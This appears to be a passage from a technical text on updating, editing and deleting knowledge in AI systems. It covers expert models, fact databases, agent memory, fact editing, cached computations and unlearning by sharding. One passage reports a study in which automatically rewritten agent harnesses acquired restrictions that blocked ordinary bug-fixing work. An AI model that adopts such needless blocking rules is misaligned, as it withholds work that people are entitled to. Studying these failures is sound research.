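*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), is a mixture-of-experts language model, meaning that each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token. In an ordinary mixture of experts, all the experts train together on all the data, but in *FlexOlmo* each data owner trains one expert on its own data and shares only the resulting weights.

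Experts trained separately tend to become incompatible. To prevent this, each owner starts with the same public model, copies its feed-forward networks, and trains only the copy alongside the original public expert, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Every new expert therefore learns to work with the same public expert. Without this step, the average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

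The router needs similar treatment, because nobody can train it on all the data. It has one row of numbers per expert, and each owner trains only the row for its own expert. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it matches that kind of text even before training. The maker combines the experts by stacking their rows, and can later remove an expert without further training by deleting its row and weights.

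When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Since no other expert has trained on the news data, deleting the expert removes the data's influence much more reliably than training the model to forget it. An optional step weakens this guarantee slightly by tuning the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's private ones, so the private data can influence which documents the router's other rows learn from.

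Separate training also lowers performance. With four experts, *FlexOlmo* averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data with twice as much computation. With the same computation as *FlexOlmo*, and therefore only half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3. The full version of *FlexOlmo*, with eight experts, uses 20 billion weights for each token, while the public model it was built from has 7 billion in total.

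Removal works only for whole experts. If one guest's name appears in the hotel manuals, the maker must either discard the hotel expert or retrain it. Training each expert took 50 billion tokens in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The method is also unsuitable for correcting facts, because the public expert stays in the model and may have learned the same fact from other sources.

### Moving facts into a database

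A database can hold each fact in its own entry. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep many facts out of a model's weights from the start. For example, a model needs to learn from a sentence about Napoleon's birth that people are born on a date and in a place, but it doesn't need to memorise that he was born in Ajaccio on 15 August 1769 if it can look this up.

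Before pretraining, a language model finds such facts in the training text and writes each one to the database in the form (entity, relation) → value. It also inserts a lookup request and its result where each fact occurs in the text. This produced 54.6 million entries from about three billion tokens of Wikipedia.

During training, the loss excludes the values looked up in the database, so the model learns to write requests and use the returned values but is not trained to predict the values themselves. When the finished model writes a request, a program searches the database for the closest match and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

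A model of this kind with 382 million weights got 31.9% of its facts right when writing short biographies. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, got 14.0%, and Llama 2, with seven billion weights, got 34.0%. The two smaller models did about equally well on tests of general language understanding. Here the localised design improved factual accuracy even before any updates, although the lookups add tokens to both training and use.

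Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a set of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions about each, by deleting the database entries for 5% of the material. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model never trained on the deleted part. The deletion did not affect the model's other abilities, whereas the best competing method, which trains the model to forget, made it worse at other things.

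Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge still remains in the weights. With its database switched off, the 382-million-weight model correctly completed 38.5% of short factual statements, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model, though it may have guessed some answers from the wording. After deleting an entry, an owner should therefore test whether the model can still produce the fact.

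The experiments covered only small models and facts that fit the entity-relation-value form, such as "glass goes out on Thursday". For material that doesn't fit, such as "go carefully on the stairs when the dog is about", a designer can use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones in the model's prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on models with 355 million weights, retrieval did worse than the database on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much better at completing statements (75.8% against 58.7%). Retrieval also works with a model that somebody else has trained.

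### Memories and instructions around a frozen model

Designers of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, often leave the model's weights unchanged. Instead, the agent learns by writing notes, saving skills and revising its own instructions, which it rereads when needed. These are all part of what engineers call the harness, which is everything around the model.

In the position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose dividing a learning system into three parts. A core model supplies general abilities, a working memory holds what the current task needs, and a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences. New information enters working memory, where the agent can use it immediately, and whatever may be useful later then goes into long-term memory. At long intervals, the system trains the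 core model on what has accumulated.

The comparison of storage methods shows the same trade-off as the overlap calculation. Separate text entries are quick to add, easy to delete and unlikely to interfere with one another, but they take up more space and generalise poorly. A neural network that stores many memories in shared weights is compact and generalises well, but its memories interfere and are hard to delete one by one. The proposal aims to combine the advantages by using both kinds of storage, but it has not been tested experimentally. Its occasional training also makes deletion harder, because once the core model has absorbed a memory, deleting the text entry no longer deletes the knowledge.

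Separate entries can also go wrong without any training. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, that outdated knowledge often isn't marked as expired and still comes up as relevant in a search. If the robot adds a note that glass goes out on Thursday but keeps the old note about Tuesday, it may retrieve either. The survey also cites evidence that unlimited memory makes agents perform worse, because early errors spread to later entries.

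In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness-level forgetting" for the loss of earlier abilities in an agent whose model is frozen. It happens because entries that are stored separately interact when the agent uses them. The agent can retrieve a new memory in place of the one it used to retrieve for an old question, and a revised skill can change how it uses a tool in other tasks.

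Their remedy is to test each proposed change before adopting it. The system keeps a set of test cases from earlier tasks, which the part that proposes changes never sees. It accepts a change only if the change

- improves performance on the current task by a set amount,
- breaks no more than b of the earlier cases that the agent now gets right, and
- produces valid outputs and tool calls.

The researchers varied b while an agent learned four kinds of reasoning question one after another, with 80 test cases from each earlier kind. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in percentage points, from an earlier task's best score to its final score.

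| Earlier cases a change may break (b) | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.0 |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5 |

Some forgetting remained even when b was zero, because the check covers only a sample of what the agent can do. The best limit varied between experiments. With a newer model on the same four kinds of question, the agent reached 76.1% without a limit and 70.7% with the strictest limit, and forgot less than half a point in both cases. On simulated household tasks, the final scores were within about one point of each other, but the agent forgot 10.9 points without a limit and 2.6 with the strictest. Checking also takes more work as tasks accumulate. At 80 cases per task, an agent that has learned ten tasks must run 800 cases for each change it considers.

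Forgetting can be much worse when nothing protects earlier tasks. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let two automatic methods rewrite a coding agent's harness, first for one kind of programming task and then for another, while the model stayed frozen. One method raised the agent's success rate at fixing bugs to 94%, but after five more rounds of rewriting aimed at adding features, that rate fell to 32%. When the second task was writing tests, both methods left the agent almost unable to fix bugs.

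The researchers traced most of the failures to checks that the harness had acquired for the later task. One check rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. This makes sense when the task is to write tests, but fixing a bug requires changing the program. Adding this check to the best bug-fixing harness lowered its success rate from 96% to zero. Adding a new set of working steps and restrictions instead lowered it to 66%, while adding new rules about time limits left it at 96% but made the agent take 79% longer.

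The check is only a few lines of code, so it is about as localised as knowledge can be, and an engineer could delete it in a minute. It did so much damage because every submission passes through it. Designers therefore have to consider which inputs a piece of knowledge will affect, as well as where the system stores it. A note about the glass collection matters only when someone asks about rubbish, while an instruction to confirm every action with the owner affects everything the robot does.

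One remedy is to attach a condition to each rule. In an early version of the experiment, one harness learned to require tests only for test-writing tasks, but it recognised those tasks by a fixed phrase in the benchmark's wording. After the researchers reworded the tasks, the rewriting methods no longer produced such conditions.

### Looking for facts after ordinary training

All of these designs require a decision before the knowledge is added. It would be more convenient to train a model in the usual way, find where it stores a fact, and change only that part.

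ROME, an influential attempt that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, built on causal tracing, which finds the internal activity that carries a fact. The researchers give the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble its representation of the subject so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activity at one point in the network at a time and see where this brings the answer back. The strongest effects tended to come from feed-forward layers in the early to middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

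ROME treats a matrix W in one of these layers as a store that returns a value Wk for each key k, where the key represents the subject. To make the key k* return a new value v*, the simplest change is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k* · k*).

For any other key k, the output then changes by (v* − Wk*) × (k* · k)/(k* · k*). As in the earlier overlap calculation, the edit has no effect on keys at right angles to k* and a large effect on similar ones. ROME adjusts the formula to protect keys that are common in ordinary text, and its successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers.

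*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing does not indicate which layer to edit. The paper concluded that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a sentence, but the best place to change the model's output may be somewhere else. Tracing was still somewhat useful for choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

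More recent work looks less at where a single fact is stored and more at which facts are near it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found more unwanted changes when the edited fact was close, in the edited layer, to facts that should have stayed the same, and also when such facts were densely packed. The formula for W′ would predict this, although the data are correlational. An editor can measure the crowding before an edit, but in an ordinary model the facts near the collection day may be ones that should not change.

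### When one changed fact implies others

An edit that changes only the intended fact can still leave the system wrong about things that follow from it. If the glass collection moves to Thursday, the robot should put the box out on Wednesday evening instead of Monday evening, and stop telling the owner that glass and paper are collected on the same day. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects.

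*RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the kinds of related facts that a standard benchmark tests after a model is edited. Some follow logically from the new fact, some require combining it with another fact, and some involve the same subject under a different name. The benchmark also includes facts that should not change. Edited models do worst on questions that combine facts, and their performance falls as the questions require more steps.

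*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that editing methods typically get over 90% of the edited facts right but struggle to exceed 50% on the facts those edits imply. If a change implies five other facts, and each has an independent 50% chance of being updated correctly, the chance that all five will be is about 3%.

Qin and colleagues tested whether gradient overlap explains which consequences follow. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, each with a question q and an answer a, they computed

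GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where P is the probability that the model gives the answer and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is the inner product from the start of the section, divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The higher the similarity, the more the edit improved answers about the related fact, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, so the measure is less useful for predicting damage.

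The overlap between two statements' gradients doesn't reliably reflect their logical relationship. In one example, an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian. The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the sentence and its negation have very similar gradients. When asked which language he speaks, they tended to output "Syria" instead of "Arabic". When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, the gradients barely overlapped and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

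A change to shared weights therefore spreads to whatever has similar gradients. Separate storage, such as a database, doesn't spread changes at all, so if the robot has one entry for the collection day and another for the evening when the box goes out, correcting the first leaves the second wrong.

Databases are usually designed to store each independent fact once and work out the rest when needed. The robot would store "Thursday" and a rule that boxes go out the evening before. *RIPPLECOT* proposes a similar approach for language models, putting the new fact in the prompt and having the model reason from it step by step. This takes more computation for each answer, and the steps can fail. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of three is right only 86% of the time.

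Some consequences of an update don't follow from any rule. If the robot has always mopped the hall on Wednesday evenings, the glass box will now be in the way. Changing the collection day takes one edit, but the robot still needs to notice the conflict and ask its owner whether to reschedule the mopping or move the box.

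## Saving intermediate results so that an update does not start from scratch

A robot that stores "Thursday" and a rule that boxes go out the evening before has to apply the rule whenever its owner asks about the box. That takes almost no time, but planning every route through a flat may take minutes, and training a network may take weeks. A designer can have the system store the result of such a slow computation as a cached quantity. This saves work only if an update leaves the result's inputs unchanged, or changes them in a way that the system can correct for with little computation.

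Suppose the robot computes an answer in two stages, h(g(a), b), where g takes 100 GPU-hours and h takes one. If the robot stores g(a), an update takes one GPU-hour instead of 101 when only b changes, but still takes 101 when a changes. If nine updates in ten change only b, the average update takes 11 GPU-hours. If only half do, it takes 51. To choose what to store, designers therefore need the same forecast of likely changes that they need to draw module boundaries.

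### Adding one example to a regression

Linear regression fits a linear model, with one weight for each of d features. Unlike a neural network, it has a formula for the best weights. Let X be a table with one row of features for each of n examples, and let y list the correct answers. The weights that minimise the squared error, plus a small penalty λ on large weights, are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Computing XᵀX takes about nd² operations, and inverting the result takes about d³. With a thousand features and a million examples, that is 10¹² plus 10⁹ operations.

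Now suppose the system stores the inverse matrix, Q = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, along with the weights. When a new example arrives with features x and correct answer y, the system computes

k = Qx / (1 + xᵀQx)

and then makes two changes:

w′ = w + k(y − xᵀw)

Q′ = Q − kxᵀQ.

The term in brackets is the error on the new example, and k sets how far each weight moves for each unit of error. Mathematicians call the change to Q a rank-one update because it adds some multiple of the same row to each row of Q. The update takes on the order of d² operations, about a million here, and gives the same weights as solving the whole problem again, apart from rounding errors.

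The robot could use this to estimate its battery use per metre. With one feature, Q is 1 divided by the sum of the squared distances (leaving out λ). If that sum is 100, Q is 0.01. The current estimate is 2 units per metre, but a trip of 5 metres takes 15 units, 5 more than the predicted 10. Then k = 0.05/1.25 = 0.04, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.04 × 5 = 2.2. Recomputing from all the trips gives 275/125, which is also 2.2.

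The same formulas with the signs reversed remove an example exactly, which few learning systems can do as easily, but the example must still be available.

Instead of storing the inverse, the system could store just the two sums, XᵀX and Xᵀy, and solve for the weights when it needs them.

| Stored from earlier examples | Operations for one new example | With d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
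| Raw data only | nd² + d³ | about 10¹² |
| The sums XᵀX and Xᵀy | d² + d³ | about 10⁹ |
| The inverse and the weights | about d² | about 10⁶ |

With the sums stored, the computation needed for an update doesn't depend on the number of old examples. Storing the inverse as well avoids the d³ operations of a new inversion, which matters if the system has to use each example immediately. If new examples arrive in batches much larger than d, inverting once per batch adds little to the computation needed to process them.

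### The same method on top of a neural network

A linear model recognises images badly from raw pixels but can do well from a good network's internal features. In analytic continual learning, a pretrained network turns each input into a list of features, and only the linear classifier on top changes. *SPARCL* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the learner sees each example once, adds it to the two sums and solves for the classifier. *AL-GNN* (2025) applies the idea to data made up of linked items and updates its classifier recursively. The sums do not depend on the order of the examples, so new classes don't overwrite old ones.

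Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025) tested an extended version in *AnaCP* on image datasets split into ten groups of classes. Their method learned one group at a time without keeping the images. They compared it with a linear classifier and with the network itself fine-tuned using LoRA adapters, both trained on all the groups at once. The table gives accuracy after the last group.

| Pretrained network | Dataset | AnaCP, one group at a time | Linear classifier, all data at once | Fine-tuned network, all data at once |
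|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-v2 | CIFAR-100 | 92.15% | 89.29% | 93.35% |
| DINO-v2 | ImageNet-R | 86.60% | 82.49% | 88.79% |
| DINO-v2 | Cars | 90.65% | 86.84% | 89.92% |
| MoCo-v3 | CIFAR-100 | 83.70% | 83.81% | 87.45% |
| MoCo-v3 | ImageNet-R | 67.30% | 59.16% | 73.54% |

With DINO-v2, which learned from a much larger collection of images, the performance penalty was at most about two percentage points, and there was none on cars. With the weaker MoCo-v3 features, it rose to about four points on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet-R. The cached sums are therefore most useful when the pretrained network already makes the distinctions that later updates will need. The method needs modest storage, about 107 million numbers for 200 classes, mostly in tables that do not grow with the number of classes.

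This method requires the pretrained network to stay fixed. XᵀX is a sum of products of each image's features, and retraining the network changes those features for every image. Each image's contribution can't be recovered from the sum, so the system can't correct it without the original images. Momeni and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network only on the first group of classes, then freeze it.

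They still wanted the features to adapt to later classes, so they added a layer above the frozen network and recomputed it from cached sums after each group. The final classifier takes its input from this layer, so any sums stored for the classifier would be out of date after every group. They instead stored a summary of the frozen features below the layer, consisting of an average for each class and one shared table of how the features vary together. After each group, the program draws 100 artificial examples per class from this summary, passes them through the current layer and solves for a new classifier. When the system was told which group an image came from, its accuracy on the first group was 98.7% at the start and 98.6% after all ten groups. In general, a cache stays valid longer if designers place it below every part of the system they expect to change.

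### Separating what an agent wants from where its actions lead

An inverse matrix can also help when goals change. In reinforcement learning, the value V of a state is the total reward that the agent expects from that state onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is usually a little below one. Let r list the reward in each state, and let P give the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = r + γPV. Rearranging gives

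V = Mr, with M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Peter Dayan introduced M in 1993 as the successor representation. Each entry is the expected number of future visits to one state when the agent starts from another, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose the robot always goes from A to B to C, where the trip ends, and γ is 0.9. M is then:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
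| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the only reward is 10 at C, then V(A) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When the owner doubles the reward to 20, the robot multiplies M by the new list of rewards and gets V(A) = 16.2 at once. A robot that stored only the values, and corrected each from the next as it moved, would need three trips, correcting C on the first, B on the second and A on the third.

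If somebody opens a door that leads straight from A to C, and the robot starts using it, the cached M is wrong. The value of A should now be 0.9 × 20 = 18, but M still gives 16.2. Because only one row of P has changed, the rank-one method can repair M without a full inversion. With 10,000 positions on the floor plan, the repair takes on the order of 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹². The cache is less useful when the robot moves to another home than when it gets a new owner, because a move changes nearly every row of P and the robot would have to build M again.

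Even a new owner can make M misleading, because P describes the robot's current behaviour. Suppose the robot could go from B to a state D but never does because D has no reward, so M shows no visits to D from A. If the new owner puts a reward of 100 at D, M still gives V(A) = 16.2, although the robot could expect 81 from A by going to D. The robot would choose D if it reached B and compared its next steps, but at A it may choose another errand worth 30 and never get to B. M gives correct values for new rewards under the old behaviour, so it needs an update whenever the new rewards call for different behaviour.

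### Keeping a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls

No formula gives the best weights for a large neural network. Developers can store a checkpoint instead of an inverse matrix. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some point in training, usually saved with the optimiser's internal state.

An earlier checkpoint is often a better starting point for an update than the finished model. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards zero as training ends. Smaller steps let the weights settle, which improves the model's performance, but they also make further learning slow. Raising the rate again undoes some of the settling.

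*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains how LLM-jp-4's developers produced finished language models without ending the main training run. They raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then held it constant. Whenever they needed a finished model, they copied the current checkpoint and trained the copy while lowering its rate to zero, and the main run continued unchanged. A conventional cosine schedule instead lowers the rate along a curve that ends at a step chosen in advance, so any checkpoint from the middle of the run already has a reduced rate. In a trial at the 100,000-step scale, holding the rate constant and then lowering it over 20,000 steps gave a lower final loss than the cosine schedule.

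How much compute this saves depends on the size of the update. Suppose the main run has reached 80,000 steps, finishing a model takes another 20,000, and new data adds 10,000 steps of training. Continuing the main run and finishing a new copy takes 30,000 steps, while starting from scratch takes 110,000. But 20,000 of those 30,000 steps go into finishing a copy that the main run can't use, so each release repeats them. If the same data arrives in ten equal portions and the developers release a model after each, the total is 210,000 steps. As with full retraining, letting small updates accumulate takes fewer steps.

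Keeping more than one checkpoint also helps. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes language models that the e-commerce company trained further on its own data with the same kind of schedule. The company had limited search data, and search performance tended to get worse late in the constant phase. Its engineers tested several checkpoints and finished training from the best one, which was not the latest.

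### How much compute continued training saves

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the best large comparison of continued training with retraining. The researchers used 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, and language models with three billion weights. Each continually trained model first learned from 110 billion tokens of the earliest snapshot. The researchers divided the rest of its training text equally among the 113 later months, or about three billion tokens a month in the largest runs. For retraining, they used a series of seven models, one trained from scratch roughly every two years.

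The best continual method used 440 billion tokens in total, while the series used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as much computation. The continual method did about as well on old web text and better on text from the current month, partly because it produced a new model every month, while the latest model in the series could be nearly two years old. Retraining from scratch every month under the same rules would have taken about 19 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continual method.

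Li and colleagues got this saving by continuing each month from the previous finished model, not from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell. Each time, they raised the rate again, but to a much lower peak than in the original training, and they reduced this peak further over the years. They also took half of each month's training text from earlier months. Without this replay, the models forgot much of what they had learned from older web text. Getting the same saving therefore requires keeping the old data as well as the old weights, and the researchers did not count the cost of storing that data.

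Still, no continual method matched retraining on every test. The retrained series predicted more accurately the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library. It also scored 50.6 on a set of general language tasks, against 49.3 for the best continual method. For PyTorch, a newer library, replay made predictions worse because much of the old text predated its release.

### The warm-start problem

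Continuing from old weights can also damage a model without lowering its training accuracy. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared image classifiers trained on all of a dataset from random weights with warm-started ones, which were trained on half of the data until they stopped improving and then on all of it. The table shows accuracy on held-out images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

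| Model and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, plain gradient steps | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient steps | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Both ResNets fitted their training images equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. Warm starting did not significantly harm logistic regression on any of the three datasets. Logistic regression's loss has a single lowest point, so training reaches nearly the same weights wherever it starts. A deep network can fit its training data in many ways, and its starting weights affect which one training reaches.

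The damage was hard to avoid. A few passes through half of the data were enough to cause it, and when new images arrived a thousand at a time, the gap widened with each round. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched those with random starts, but took about as long to train. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights, so the training had in effect discarded the cached result.

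Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round, the program multiplies every weight by a number λ between zero and one and adds a little random noise:

θ ← λθ + noise.

In simple networks, shrinking all the weights makes the predictions less confident without changing which answer ranks highest. In a warm-started network, new examples produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrinking the weights also reduces this imbalance. A smaller λ generally gave better accuracy but longer training, so λ controls how much of the cached computation the system keeps.

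These were small image classifiers that trained on the same pictures many times. Li and colleagues' language models trained on much more varied text, with a new portion each month, which may be why they lost less. Still, one of their models showed a hint of the problem. It started from the 2013 checkpoint, trained on all the later months mixed together, and scored 49.9 on the general tasks, below the 50.6 of a model trained from scratch. The warm-start problem resembles the loss of plasticity, but Ash and Adams found it after a single change of data. Before relying on checkpoints, a designer should train at least one fresh model on the same data and compare the two on new examples.

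### Splitting the training data so that deletions stay small

Adding data to a checkpoint is easier than removing it, because all training after an example appears depends on that example. The expert models in *FlexOlmo* let an owner withdraw a whole body of data, but removing one hotel guest's data still means retraining the expert that learned from the hotel's manuals. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, a method for removing single examples.

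SISA divides the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each without exchanging information between models, and combines their predictions by vote. If someone withdraws an example, the engineers retrain only the model whose shard contained it. The other models remain valid because nothing used to train them has changed. With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data.

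The benefit shrinks quickly when deletions arrive in batches. With 20 shards, the probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 after one random deletion and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, after 20. In general, K random deletions affect an average of S[1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ] out of S shards.

| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
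| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling the 20 deletions one at a time would be worse, since retraining on 5% of the data 20 times amounts to one full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three deletions per shard.

Dividing each shard into slices reduces the remaining work. Within a shard, the program trains on one slice, saves a checkpoint, adds a second slice, trains on both, and so on. After a deletion, it retrains from the last checkpoint saved before the affected slice was added. With four slices, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, because each adds a slice. A deletion from the first slice requires repeating all 10 units, while one from the last requires repeating only 4. The average over the four slices is 7.5 units, a quarter less than starting from scratch.

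Adding more slices speeds up retraining surprisingly little. With R slices, a single deletion requires on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training, so even an unlimited number of slices can make retraining at most 1.5 times as fast. Early checkpoints save little training, and late ones are seldom usable because a random deletion is equally likely to come from any slice. When several deletions are handled together, training restarts at the earliest affected slice. Slicing did not reduce accuracy when the models trained for long enough, and disk space is much cheaper than processor time.

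### What small shards do to accuracy

Each model in SISA learns from only a fraction of the data, and voting doesn't fully make up for the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On records of shopping purchases, removing 8 examples was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and on photographs of house numbers, removing 18 was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

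ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so each of 20 shards contains only about 64 pictures per class for its model to train on. Even on the simpler tasks, accuracy fell by more than five points with more than 20 shards.

Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained network reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. When the models started from a network trained on public images, splitting CIFAR-100 into ten shards lowered accuracy by about four points and top-five accuracy by less than one. The public network can be saved and reused because deleting private data never affects it. The deletion guarantee does not cover the public images, so the owner needs to be sure that nobody will withdraw them.

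In *Coded Machine Unlearning* (2020), Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami tried to ease the trade-off for regression by mixing the data before training. Their method adds together random combinations of shards, so each example in a mixed shard combines several original ones and each small model learns indirectly from more of the data. They report better predictions for the same amount of retraining per deletion. But a deleted example affects every mixed shard it went into, so heavier mixing means more retraining.

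Engineers could avoid most of this by adjusting the weights of an ordinary model until it no longer shows the deleted knowledge. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models and removing it, and found that most such shortcuts are shallow. In their experiments, small changes to the weights brought back much of the knowledge a model had seemingly forgotten. Where the law or a contract requires real removal, retraining from a checkpoint that never depended on the data is much safer.

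### Putting likely deletions together

Random placement makes sense only if every example is equally likely to be deleted. Suppose hotel guests supplied 10% of the robot's training examples but will make 90% of the deletion requests. The maker could put the guests' data into five shards, each holding 2% of the full dataset, and everyone else's into 15 shards holding 6% each. A single deletion then means retraining on 2.4% of the data on average, instead of 5% with random placement. For a batch of 20 deletions, the average share retrained falls from 64% to about 21%.

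Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea for an imaginary company in three countries with different attitudes to privacy. One country supplied a tenth of the data and about half of the expected deletions. Their program sorted the examples by how likely each was to be deleted, then filled each shard to the same expected number of deletions. They report that this reduced retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform shards. They also warn about fairness, because the people most likely to withdraw their data may be those for whom a model already works badly.

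*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) assigns examples to shards without forecasting who will withdraw. It estimates how strongly each example influences the model's predictions, groups examples with similar features, and tends to put influential members of a group in the same shard. This is meant to keep together examples that people delete together, such as all the pictures of one kind. When a shard's model retrains, it also learns from the outputs of the unaffected models, which restores some of the accuracy lost by training the shards' models separately.

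They summarise the method as retraining 4 to 5 of 10 shards instead of 8 to 9, but the savings were smaller in their individual experiments. The method retrained 7 shards instead of 10 after they removed a group of animals from CIFAR-100, and 8 instead of 10 in one test on film reviews. In the five main comparisons, the time per deletion changed by less than 7% in either direction.

On CIFAR-10, the method took 81.2 minutes to remove the cat pictures, compared with 86.7 for ordinary SISA. Both took longer than the 59.9 minutes SISA needed to train all ten shards initially. The method was better than SISA at deletion. Its accuracy on the removed cats fell to 12.3%, close to the 10% of random guessing, while SISA's fell to 18.6%. Its accuracy on the other classes was 1.5 points higher than SISA's.

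Learning from the other models also weakens the isolation that made the cache safe to reuse. If the model for shard 3 helped to retrain the model for shard 7, and someone later withdraws an example from shard 3, both models depend on that example. S K and colleagues therefore record which models helped to train which others, and retrain every model that the deleted data could have reached. In a sequence of eight requests designed to be difficult, retraining spread beyond the directly affected shards five times and reached all ten shards twice. Resetting all the models after every five requests would keep these chains of dependence short, but ten requests would then take a total of 998 minutes, compared with 927 for ordinary SISA.

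### When a stored result goes stale

A cached result is stale if its inputs have changed since it was computed. Stale results are dangerous because they look just like valid ones. The usual protection is to store each result with a list of its inputs and their version numbers, and to check that those versions are still current before using the result. For the robot's route table, the list might contain the floor plan and the doors the owner wants shut. For a network trained in the ordinary way, it would contain the whole dataset, so nearly any correction to the data makes the weights stale in principle.

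Some cached values can also be checked against each other. In the chain from A to C, each value should equal the reward in that state plus 0.9 times the next value, a condition known as the Bellman equation. Suppose the reward at C has doubled and the robot has corrected V(C) to 20 and V(B) to 18, but not V(A). The equation gives 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for A, but the stored value is 8.1, so the robot can tell that something is out of date. If V(B) were still 9, V(A) would pass the check even though both values were out of date, and the mismatch would appear only between B and C. A robot that checks one value at a time therefore has to follow a mismatch back through the chain until the values agree.

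How much computation an update needs depends on how far a typical change spreads. John Wentworth, a researcher who studies the theory of agents, pictures a world model as many small submodels that call on one another. A new observation changes a few of them directly. These send messages to their neighbours, which pass on smaller changes, and the messages usually fade out before they reach much of the model. For example, seeing a bird outside the window gives no information about the price of petrol. Decisions can work the same way. An agent choosing between two lunches only has to compute what would differ between them, not the value of everything it cares about. This is a proposal, and Wentworth regards the exact algorithm for large models as an open problem.

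If each submodel passes a fraction f of its change to each of b others, the total change k links away is roughly (bf)ᵏ times the original. With b = 3 and f = 0.2, the total at each link is 60% of the total at the previous one, and all the changes, including the original, add up to 2.5 times the original. With f = 0.4, each individual change still shrinks, but the total grows by 20% at every link. Updates therefore fade only if the connections are sparse as well as weak, which is another reason to keep modules nearly independent.

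Some useful quantities are designed so that the effect of a change fades slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change in reward falls below 1% of its original size only after 44 steps, which is enough to reach every room in most flats. Other changes spread only one or two links. Moving the glass collection to Thursday changes the evening for putting out the box and perhaps the evening for mopping the hall, but does not affect how the robot holds a cup.

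A designer can have the robot stop passing on changes once they are too small to matter, for example below 1%. The ignored changes add up over many updates, so the robot should also occasionally recompute its stored values from the original data, perhaps overnight while it is charging.

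## Training a model to be easy to edit

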